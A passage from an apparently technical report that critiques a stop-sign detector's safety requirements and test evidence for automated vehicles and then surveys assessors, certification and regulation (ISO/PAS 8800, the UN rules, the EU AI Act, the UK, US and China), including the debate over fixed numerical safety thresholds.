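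**Mean average precision.** A score of 0.90 guarantees only that the detector finds at least 90% of signs, while the safety requirement is 95%. Average precision cannot exceed recall, because every sign that the detector never finds adds zero to the sum. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 stop signs and gives all of them higher confidence than its false boxes. It meets the 0.90 target exactly but misses twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows. Even a score above 0.95 would only show that the detector can reach the required recall at its lowest confidence threshold, and the vehicle may use a higher one.

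The requirement also has to refer to stop signs alone. If engineers averaged the score over all 43 classes, a detector that found every sign in the other 42 classes but no stop signs would score 42/43, or about 0.98.

For the position requirement, Hawkins proposes to show that any box with too little overlap is more than 1.2 m from the true position. This would show that the overlap test rejects no acceptable boxes, but a safety argument has to show that the test rejects all the unacceptable ones.

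If the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box, a test based on intersection over union would probably accept some boxes that put the sign at the wrong distance. A box with 90% of the correct width and height has an intersection over union of 0.81, above the common thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 that Gamerdinger and colleagues give, but it makes a sign 80 m away appear to be 89 m away. Sideways errors are much less of a problem, since a box for a 75 cm sign fails the 0.5 threshold once it is more than 25 cm to one side. Engineers could avoid these difficulties by testing the three safety requirements directly, at the confidence threshold set in the vehicle.

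An assessor would also ask where the 95% and the 80 m come from, because Hawkins describes the calculation without publishing its inputs. Even with no delay before braking, a car that slows at a comfortable 3 m/s² can stop within 80 m only if it is travelling at about 49 mph (79 km/h) or less. It needs 120 m to stop from 60 mph, the usual limit on British single carriageways. The requirement may suit an urban vehicle, but the operational design domain would have to exclude faster roads or permit harder braking.

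The limit on false detections is ambiguous. It could mean that the detector may report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames, or in up to 99% of them. The 99% could also refer to the confidence score, in which case false boxes with lower confidence would not count. The journal paper makes the intended meaning clear by giving the limit as less than 1% in each frame.

Even this is lenient without further checks. At ten frames a second, a false-positive rate of 1% produces a false stop sign about every ten seconds. If the vehicle required three detections in a row, and the errors were independent, false stop signs would fall to about one every 28 hours. However, a detector that mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign in one frame will probably do so in the next.

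Mean average precision gives little information about false detections unless the test contains a realistic proportion of frames without stop signs. Suppose one frame in 1,000 on the road shows a stop sign. In 100,000 frames, a detector that only just meets both requirements would find 95 real signs and report 999 false ones, so only 9% of its detections would be right. If every test image contained a stop sign, the same detector could have perfect precision.

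### Analysis of the data

The condition table has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, but the dataset averages about 1,200 images per class, so an average class is too small to include even one image of each combination. The data requirement covers only "viable" combinations, but excluding impossible ones may not be enough. If glare comes only from the sun and so never occurs in the dark, 1,296 combinations remain.

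The number of different signs is probably much smaller still. Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its size and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer*. It has 51,840 images in 43 classes, with 30 images of each physical sign. This makes 1,728 signs, or about 40 per class. The match with the number of combinations is a coincidence. All 30 images of a sign come from one drive past it, so they show the same damage and usually the same weather. Detecting all 40 signs in a class would show only that the miss rate is below about 7%.

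If this is the dataset, three further problems arise:

- *The images do not suit a detector.* Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* describes each image as a single sign with a narrow border. A network can learn from such images to tell signs apart, but it also has to learn to find them in a street. The institute's separate collection of full scenes, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has only 900 images.
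- *There are no night images.* Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video, all in daytime. Hawkins reports a shortage only of heavy rain, but images for the "dark" level would be scarce too.
- *The internal test may be too easy.* Stallkamp and colleagues kept all images of a sign in the same set so that the sets would be independent. Hawkins specifies only that 20% of the images in each class go into the test set. If the developers chose them at random, about 24 images of a typical sign would be in the training data and 6 in the test.

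Engineers can make a reasonable case without testing every combination. The six conditions contain 183 different pairs of levels, such as heavy rain with severe damage, and a single image covers 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen signs per class could cover all the pairs. They could then add the combinations of three or more conditions that experts consider most dangerous, and collect enough independent signs in each to estimate an error rate.

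**British roads.** Removing the German signs that Britain does not use still leaves the data without the British signs that Germany does not use. The German benchmark includes speed limits of 80, 100 and 120, which do not appear on British signs, but not 40, which is common in Britain. These images cannot meet the requirement for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, and merging the wildlife warnings moves the data further from it.

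Stop signs are a favourable case because Germany and Britain both use a red octagon with the word "STOP". But British traffic drives on the left, so most signs appear on the opposite side of the image, and a detector trained on full German scenes may have learned to rely on their position.

Small differences in design can matter for other signs. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) found that networks trained on synthetic images generalised poorly to pictogram designs missing from the training data, even between these two neighbouring countries. Existing British data would not be enough to settle the question. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combined sign images from around the world, and the British collection it lists has only 2,217 examples in 8 classes.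 The German images are useful for training, but an assessor would need verification images from British roads.

### Analysis of the weather tests

The haze result may not describe a stop-sign detector. Hawkins calls the selected network "Model 3b", but in the *DeepCert* study, Paterson and colleagues used the name 3B for a network that classifies seven German speed-limit signs. They measured its accuracy because mean average precision, as used for detectors, applies only to networks that draw boxes. The journal paper on the stop-sign example labels its haze plot "illustrative", so the plot is probably a demonstration of the method.

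Taken at face value, the result is still hard to relate to fog. An ε of 0.5 leaves half of the contrast. In the optical model used earlier for pedestrians in fog, a sign loses half of its contrast at these distances and visibilities:

| Distance to the sign | Visibility at which ε is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 87 m |
| 50 m | 216 m |
| 80 m | 346 m |

If visibility is 100 m, a sign 80 m away keeps only 9% of its contrast, which corresponds to an ε of 0.91. A detector that works up to 0.5 could therefore fail at the far end of the required range in fog that is well short of extreme. The example gives no visibility for "high" fog, so it cannot rule this out. Paterson and colleagues consider the robustness requirement met only if 0.5 exceeds the levels expected in normal operation.

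The test also doesn't include the human drivers mentioned in its aim. Comparing the detector with people is feasible, since Stallkamp and colleagues had people classify the German signs and found that the best networks outperformed them. But those images were taken in daytime and had no added haze.

Testing can also miss an error at a lower level of haze than the first failure it finds. For one image of an everyday object, the *DeepCert* search first found a wrong answer at a haze level (ε) of 0.365. Formal verification, which covers every level in a range, found one at 0.072, though the network was right again at some higher levels. The two methods agreed on all 30 speed signs, but the networks verified on those signs were small and classified at most 85% of clean images correctly.

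**Synthetic images.** Success on synthetic weather indicates real robustness for some kinds of weather but not others. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, comparing each network's performance on artificially degraded images with its performance on real images in bad conditions.

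| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |

The researchers conclude that synthetic changes are a reliable substitute overall. The individual results matter more for the stop-sign example. Results in synthetic fog predicted results in real fog less well than results with overlaid pictures of frost did. A high correlation would show only that the same networks do well in both tests, not that they reach 0.90 in real fog. The study did not test sign detectors or the generative methods that Hawkins describes.

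Tests with synthetic rain have a similar problem. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) found that two existing kinds of synthetic rain generally left performance close to its clear-weather level, so a network could pass such a test and still fail in real rain. If the developers use the same generator for training and verification, the network may also learn to handle the generator's peculiarities instead of real rain.

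Synthetic weather is more convincing as training material than as evidence for verification. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, train detectors on synthetic fog that varies with distance, then continue training on real foggy images, which are scarce. Mixing fog densities let them use 25% fewer synthetic images without a statistically significant loss in performance. For verification, even a few hundred real images of separate signs in heavy rain and fog would be better evidence than thousands of altered ones.

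### Where improving one property weakens another

Balancing the classes may reduce bias against rare signs, but it can make confidence scores less reliable. A network learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. Suppose a stop sign is nine times as likely as a no-entry sign to produce a particular blurred image. After training on equal numbers of both, a well-trained network would report a stop sign with confidence 0.90. If no-entry signs are four times as common on the road, the odds that the image shows a stop sign are 9 to 4, and the correct confidence is 0.69.

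Research outside vehicle perception has found this effect repeatedly. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports that balancing barely improved how well clinical risk models separated patients with the outcome from those without it, but often made the models' probabilities substantially worse. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the damage grew as more extra examples of the rare class were added. Neither paper tested camera networks, so the size of the effect in a sign detector is unknown, although the mechanism is the same.

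The 0.90 target would not reveal the problem, because average precision depends only on how the detector ranks its boxes and would stay the same if every confidence score were halved. The verification set is also unsuitable for measuring calibration, because it contains a deliberately high proportion of difficult images. Engineers would need another set in which signs and weather conditions occur as often as they do on the road.

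Developers who know the real frequencies can correct the confidence scores by calculation. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that this works when developers balance the data by discarding common examples, but not when they use SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class. Artificial examples also change what the class looks like to the network. Developers can instead leave the data unbalanced and lower the confidence threshold for rare signs. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 study of a simpler type of model in which changing the threshold improved the balance between misses and false alarms as much as resampling did. This is weaker evidence for a neural network, which may need more examples of a rare sign to learn its appearance at all.

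Balancing classes by discarding images can also harm generalisation. The German benchmark has 3,000 images of the 50 km/h sign, from 100 physical signs. If developers cut the class to 1,200 images by removing whole signs, only 40 signs remain. They can avoid most of this loss by keeping 12 images of each of the 100 signs.

Greater robustness to one kind of image change may not mean greater robustness to another. In the *DeepCert* tests, network 3A was the most accurate on clean images and through most levels of haze, but 3B was better when the haze level (ε) rose above about 0.7 and when the contrast changed. For one speed sign, a simpler network withstood pixel changes three times as large as another network could, yet failed at a lower level of haze (0.53 compared with 0.62). Paterson and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could switch networks as haze thickens. The safety argument would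 then also have to cover the haze sensor and the switching rule.

A change can improve one attribute with little harm to others. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, using synthetic rain in 9% of the training images improved performance in real rain with limited effect in clear weather. Developers have to measure such effects after every change, including the last one before release. In the journal paper's version of the example, the engineers compress the network for the vehicle's computer, then repeat the verification on that computer to check that the detector still meets all three safety requirements.

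## Who examines the evidence and what powers they have

People can find the weaknesses in the stop-sign example only by comparing the requirements with the data and the test results. Few people outside the company that builds a car see all three. An approval authority may read a safety case and watch some test drives, while a crash investigator may get the data only after a crash.

### Four kinds of assessor

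Internal assessors work for the manufacturer or a supplier, but not for the development team. ISO 26262 requires more independence at higher integrity levels. At level D, the assessor must be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority over the release. Internal assessors can inspect the network, the training data and the failed experiments. They recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection, but the company's managers decide on the release.

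Commercial certifiers, such as Germany's TÜV companies, work under a contract with the manufacturer, and the contract determines what evidence they see. They can refuse a certificate, but the manufacturer can still sell the car without one unless a law or a customer requires it.

Type-approval authorities are government bodies that must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. They often rely on technical services, testing organisations that they designate. Defect investigators, such as those at NHTSA in the United States, examine vehicles already on the road.

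Suppose a car fails to brake for one wheelchair user in ten at night.

| Assessor | Network or behaviour? | How it could find the fault | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal assessor | Both | Test results that list wheelchair users separately | Recommend rejection |
| Commercial certifier | Depends on the contract, and may be neither | The same results, if the contract covers them | Refuse the certificate |
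| Type-approval authority | Mainly the vehicle's behaviour and the safety case | A gap in the manufacturer's list of scenarios, or a track test | Refuse approval, which blocks the sale |
| Defect investigator | Behaviour first, then possibly the network's data | Crash reports and complaints | Demand documents and order a recall |

If the car failed for one wheelchair user in 10, an approval authority that ran 20 night-time track tests with a dummy in a wheelchair would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the car failed for one in 100, the chance would be 18%. Tests with a standing dummy could not reveal the fault. The authority is therefore more likely to find such a fault by questioning the manufacturer's scenarios and results than by testing the car.

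A defect investigator can sometimes learn more about the network than an approval authority does. In a letter to Tesla, for example, NHTSA asked how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust. By then, millions of the cars were already on the road. Crash investigators at the NTSB have less power than NHTSA because they can recommend changes but cannot order a recall.

### What a certificate to ISO/PAS 8800 attests

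In August 2025, the certifier SGS-TÜV Saar awarded the Chinese carmaker Geely what it called the world's first certification to ISO/PAS 8800 (Awan, 2025, *First global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification awarded to Geely*). According to the certifier's announcement, in Automotive World's *Geely Auto awarded first global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification*, the certification covers "safety process compliance" and confirms that Geely's "safety process architecture" meets the specification.

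The certificate therefore covers how Geely organises its work, not how often any Geely network misses a pedestrian. A company could have a sound procedure for justifying test targets and still justify a weak target.

Evidence about the development process is useful because tests of a finished network cannot settle some questions. An assessor cannot tell from a detector's recall whether the developers tuned the detector on the test images, or how many versions failed before one passed. The assessor needs development records for that, and a certifier can check whether the company keeps them.

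A product certificate would be harder to award than a certificate for a company and its procedures, and would go out of date sooner. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum recall, so the certifier would have to judge the manufacturer's own argument for its targets. The certificate would cover one trained version of the network in one ODD. A buyer who sees "certified to ISO/PAS 8800" should check whether the certificate names a version and an ODD, or only a company and its procedures.

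### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts with a shared technical basis, for Level 3 systems and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm Covington, explains the legal difference:

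- UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The earliest date is therefore about 30 January 2027.

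Both texts require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer submits a safety case, and the authority reviews it along with the company's safety management system. In March 2026, Japan's representative described the drafts as relying more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after release than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules.

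The authority can examine some of the work behind the test results. Regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios, and a late proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. That would help an assessor notice, for example, that a simulator does not model glare from wet roads.

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) outlines the draft's content in six groups: driving, interaction with the user, the management system, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring after release. Prediction error, unpredictability, robustness, generalisation and bias are not among them. A manufacturer would probably need evidence on these properties to make a convincing safety case, but the outline does not require the authority to examine the network for them.

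The comparison with a human driver also depends on which drivers are chosen. Suppose drivers in a city cause an average of four injury crashes per million miles, and careful, sober drivers cause two and a half. An automated car that causes three is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the benchmark, and select appropriate reference data. The guidance does not favour any single approach.

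The rules will change as authorities gain experience. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, have asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029. The FIA, a motoring federation, likewise sees the texts as a beginning and not as "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

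### European type approval and the AI Act

The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, last consolidated in March 2026. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU will probably add the UN regulation to its type-approval system soon after adoption.

The EU's AI Act comes closest of any law to naming the properties of a network. For high-risk AI systems, Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for bias, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. But Article 2 exempts AI in products under certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle type approval, from most of the Act. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to show an authority that its pedestrian detector complies with Articles 10 and 15.

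The duties may apply to vehicles indirectly, because the AI Act amends the type-approval laws so that the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. This leaves the Commission considerable freedom. It could require miss rates for separate groups of pedestrians, or decide that a general duty to present a safety case is enough.

### Britain, the United States and China

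Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and it commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies certain safety information. The Act names none of the five network properties. It cannot fully operate without detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target.

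In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026. Existing standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to new vehicle designs, not what requirements a neural network should meet.

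The United States could adopt the UN template but doesn't have to. A country that decides against it after a domestic review only has to notify the UN forum and give its reasons. Until the United States adopts the template, a manufacturer has to satisfy only its own assessors before an American release, unless a state imposes its own conditions.

China issued a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026 and announced it in August. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The ministry's statement, reproduced in CFi.CN's *《智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. It describes three kinds of examination:

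1. Inspectors check whether the manufacturer's safety procedures cover design, production and use.
2. They check the safety file, which is similar to a safety case.
3. A third-party laboratory runs confirmatory tests on a track, on roads and in simulation, following national test standards.

The statement applies the word "robustness" to the company's safeguards and its safety file, not to the network. IGARR's *China* (2026) lists the chapters of the version available in March, and none of them is about a property of the network either. The ministry says the standard is more detailed than the UN template, particularly on the differences between Level 3 and Level 4, and has a uniform set of test scenarios.

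More specific Chinese guidance may follow. Six drafts on vehicle AI opened for comment on 10 November 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a guide that its author compiled with the help of language models and worked to verify with experts in China. The drafts cover risk assessment, the development of end-to-end driving models and the testing of AI driving systems, among other subjects. Any resulting guidance would be voluntary.

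| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who decides before sale | Network properties named |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force before about 30 January 2027 | Type-approval authority | None in NHTSA's outline of the shared content |
| EU type approval | In force for fully automated vehicles | Type-approval authority | Accuracy, robustness and bias in the AI Act, which does not apply them directly to vehicles |
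| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, but not fully in operation | Secretary of State for Transport | None |
| US federal law | In force, with no specific rule for automated driving | Manufacturer | None |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Issued, and applies from 1 July 2027 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | None in the ministry's statement |

### Monitoring and retraining after release

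Under the UN rules, manufacturers must monitor how their systems perform on the road and report significant safety events to the authorities. Such reports may not show that a camera network is getting worse if lidar makes up for its errors. To notice the change before both sensors fail in the same situation, the manufacturer would also need to record how often the camera and lidar disagree and how many pedestrians the cars met.

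According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a separate mandatory standard in China on data recorders for automated driving took effect on 1 January 2026, and guidance from the Supreme People's Court in September lets courts demand complete records when they need them to find the cause of a crash. A draft revision of China's traffic law would let authorities suspend or ban a risky automated driving system and require recalls. In Britain, the 2024 Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and lets the government suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

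Field data are also used to retrain networks, which raises the question of whether the existing approval still applies. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs states that networks in regulated safety systems do not keep learning on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which engineers must verify and validate again and an assessor must reassess. The manufacturer then distributes it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates.

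In 2022, the car manufacturers' association OICA supported the view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs its own approval, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

When an update repairs a dangerous fault, waiting for renewed approval prolongs the danger. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, and a fault causes one dangerous event per 100,000 hours. Almost three more such events would then occur during each week of waiting. But updates can also introduce faults, as Waymo's new forecasts did at stopped school buses, so skipping the review is not obviously safer.

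One way to reduce this drawback is to restrict the ODD immediately and review the retrained network before lifting the restriction. Zoox voluntarily restricted its ODD after its collision in Las Vegas. In the United States, the company could decide for itself whether the new software was good enough. A type-approval authority would review changes that affect the approval before the cars received them.

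### The ISO 8800 series and the project led by China and the United States

Standards bodies are working on more detailed requirements for the network. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects to turn it into a two-part PAS. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full international standard.

ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set out a safety lifecycle and general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI or its use. Later parts can refine these for particular methods, such as machine learning, and add application examples. The planned Part 2 goes further than the current document, which describes safety-related properties that a manufacturer *can* use in its argument. But registration is an early stage, and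 it is unclear from the published scope whether any requirement will contain a number.

A technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to particular uses is also under way. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) gives its planned number as ISO/TR 25016 and its start date as 2 June 2026. Technical reports do not impose requirements, but several worked examples from the committee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800 would help assessors, who now have to rely on examples such as Hawkins's stop-sign detector.

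Another project explicitly aims for numerical targets. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report of 8 September, describes an international standard led jointly by Chinese and American experts, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says a key figure for automated driving is at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would divide this allowance among AI subsystems and scenarios.

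It is unclear whether this project belongs to the ISO 8800 series. The report gives no ISO number, and the only approval it mentions is from China's standards administration. The project focuses on automated driving, whereas Parts 1 and 2, registered a month later, have a general scope. It could become a later part of the series, which leaves room for specific applications, but it could equally become a separate standard.

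### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Li argues for numerical limits because current international standards offer general principles but no detailed rules for automated driving. A fixed limit would let an assessor compare two manufacturers directly and would prevent a manufacturer from choosing a target that its network already meets. SMIRK's 93% accuracy target, for instance, was not based on a tolerable number of injuries.

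The significance of one failure in 10,000 hours depends heavily on what counts as a failure. At an average speed of 25 mph, a car covers 250,000 miles in 10,000 hours.

| If "failure" means | What the limit would imply |
|---|---|
| One wrong camera image | At most one wrong image in 360 million, at ten images a second |
| A situation in which the car would crash unless a human intervened | Up to four a day in a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day |
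| A crash with an injury | Four per million miles, slightly more than the 3.77 for human drivers in Waymo's five areas |

The limit would be nearly impossible for a camera network to meet under the first definition, but under the last it would permit about six times as many injury crashes as Waymo reports. Li's published remarks do not define the term, so nobody can yet say whether the proposed standard would be strict.

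The death rate also depends on how severe the failures are. The accident model described earlier would give about 5 deaths per million hours if every failure were a collision with a 40-year-old pedestrian at 50 km/h, but there would be almost none if every failure were a needless but gentle stop on an empty road.

If a failure in any one of four subsystems makes the car fail, and the car's failure allowance is divided equally among them, each may fail only once in 40,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 120,000 failure-free hours, instead of 30,000 for the whole car. But if two subsystems back each other up, each may be able to fail much more often without the car exceeding its limit. The right limit for a component therefore depends on the car's design, which is a good reason not to fix it in a standard for all cars.

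Supporters of project-specific arguments can cite the UN texts. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by Sidley, another law firm, contrasts the texts' safety-case approach with a "single, bright-line performance metric". A motorway system and a city robotaxi, for example, should not have to reach the same recall at every distance. A fixed test can also reward the wrong thing. IIHS had earlier given a high rating to the Honda that ignored reflective strips.

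AAMVA, which represents motor vehicle administrators, supports the UN draft's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements (AAMVA, 2026). Thresholds can be consistent with this preference, although it is sometimes taken as an argument against them. For example, a limit on injury crashes per million miles is performance-based because it leaves engineers free to choose the sensors and the network.

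A stronger objection to project-specific arguments is that assessors need considerable expertise to check them. They have to notice that a mean average precision of 0.90 cannot guarantee that a detector finds 95% of stop signs, or that 9,000 images show only 300 people. An authority without that expertise may approve a long, well-organised safety case that contains a weak target. It can hire experts, but they will still disagree about how much risk is tolerable unless the rules define it.

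A threshold for the whole vehicle and a project-specific argument for its components can work together. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come close to this. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. A car that failed once in 10,000 hours would meet that criterion only if at most one failure in 1,000 caused a death. The manufacturer would then have to show why at least 999 in 1,000 failures would not be fatal, given its own sensors, speeds and roads.
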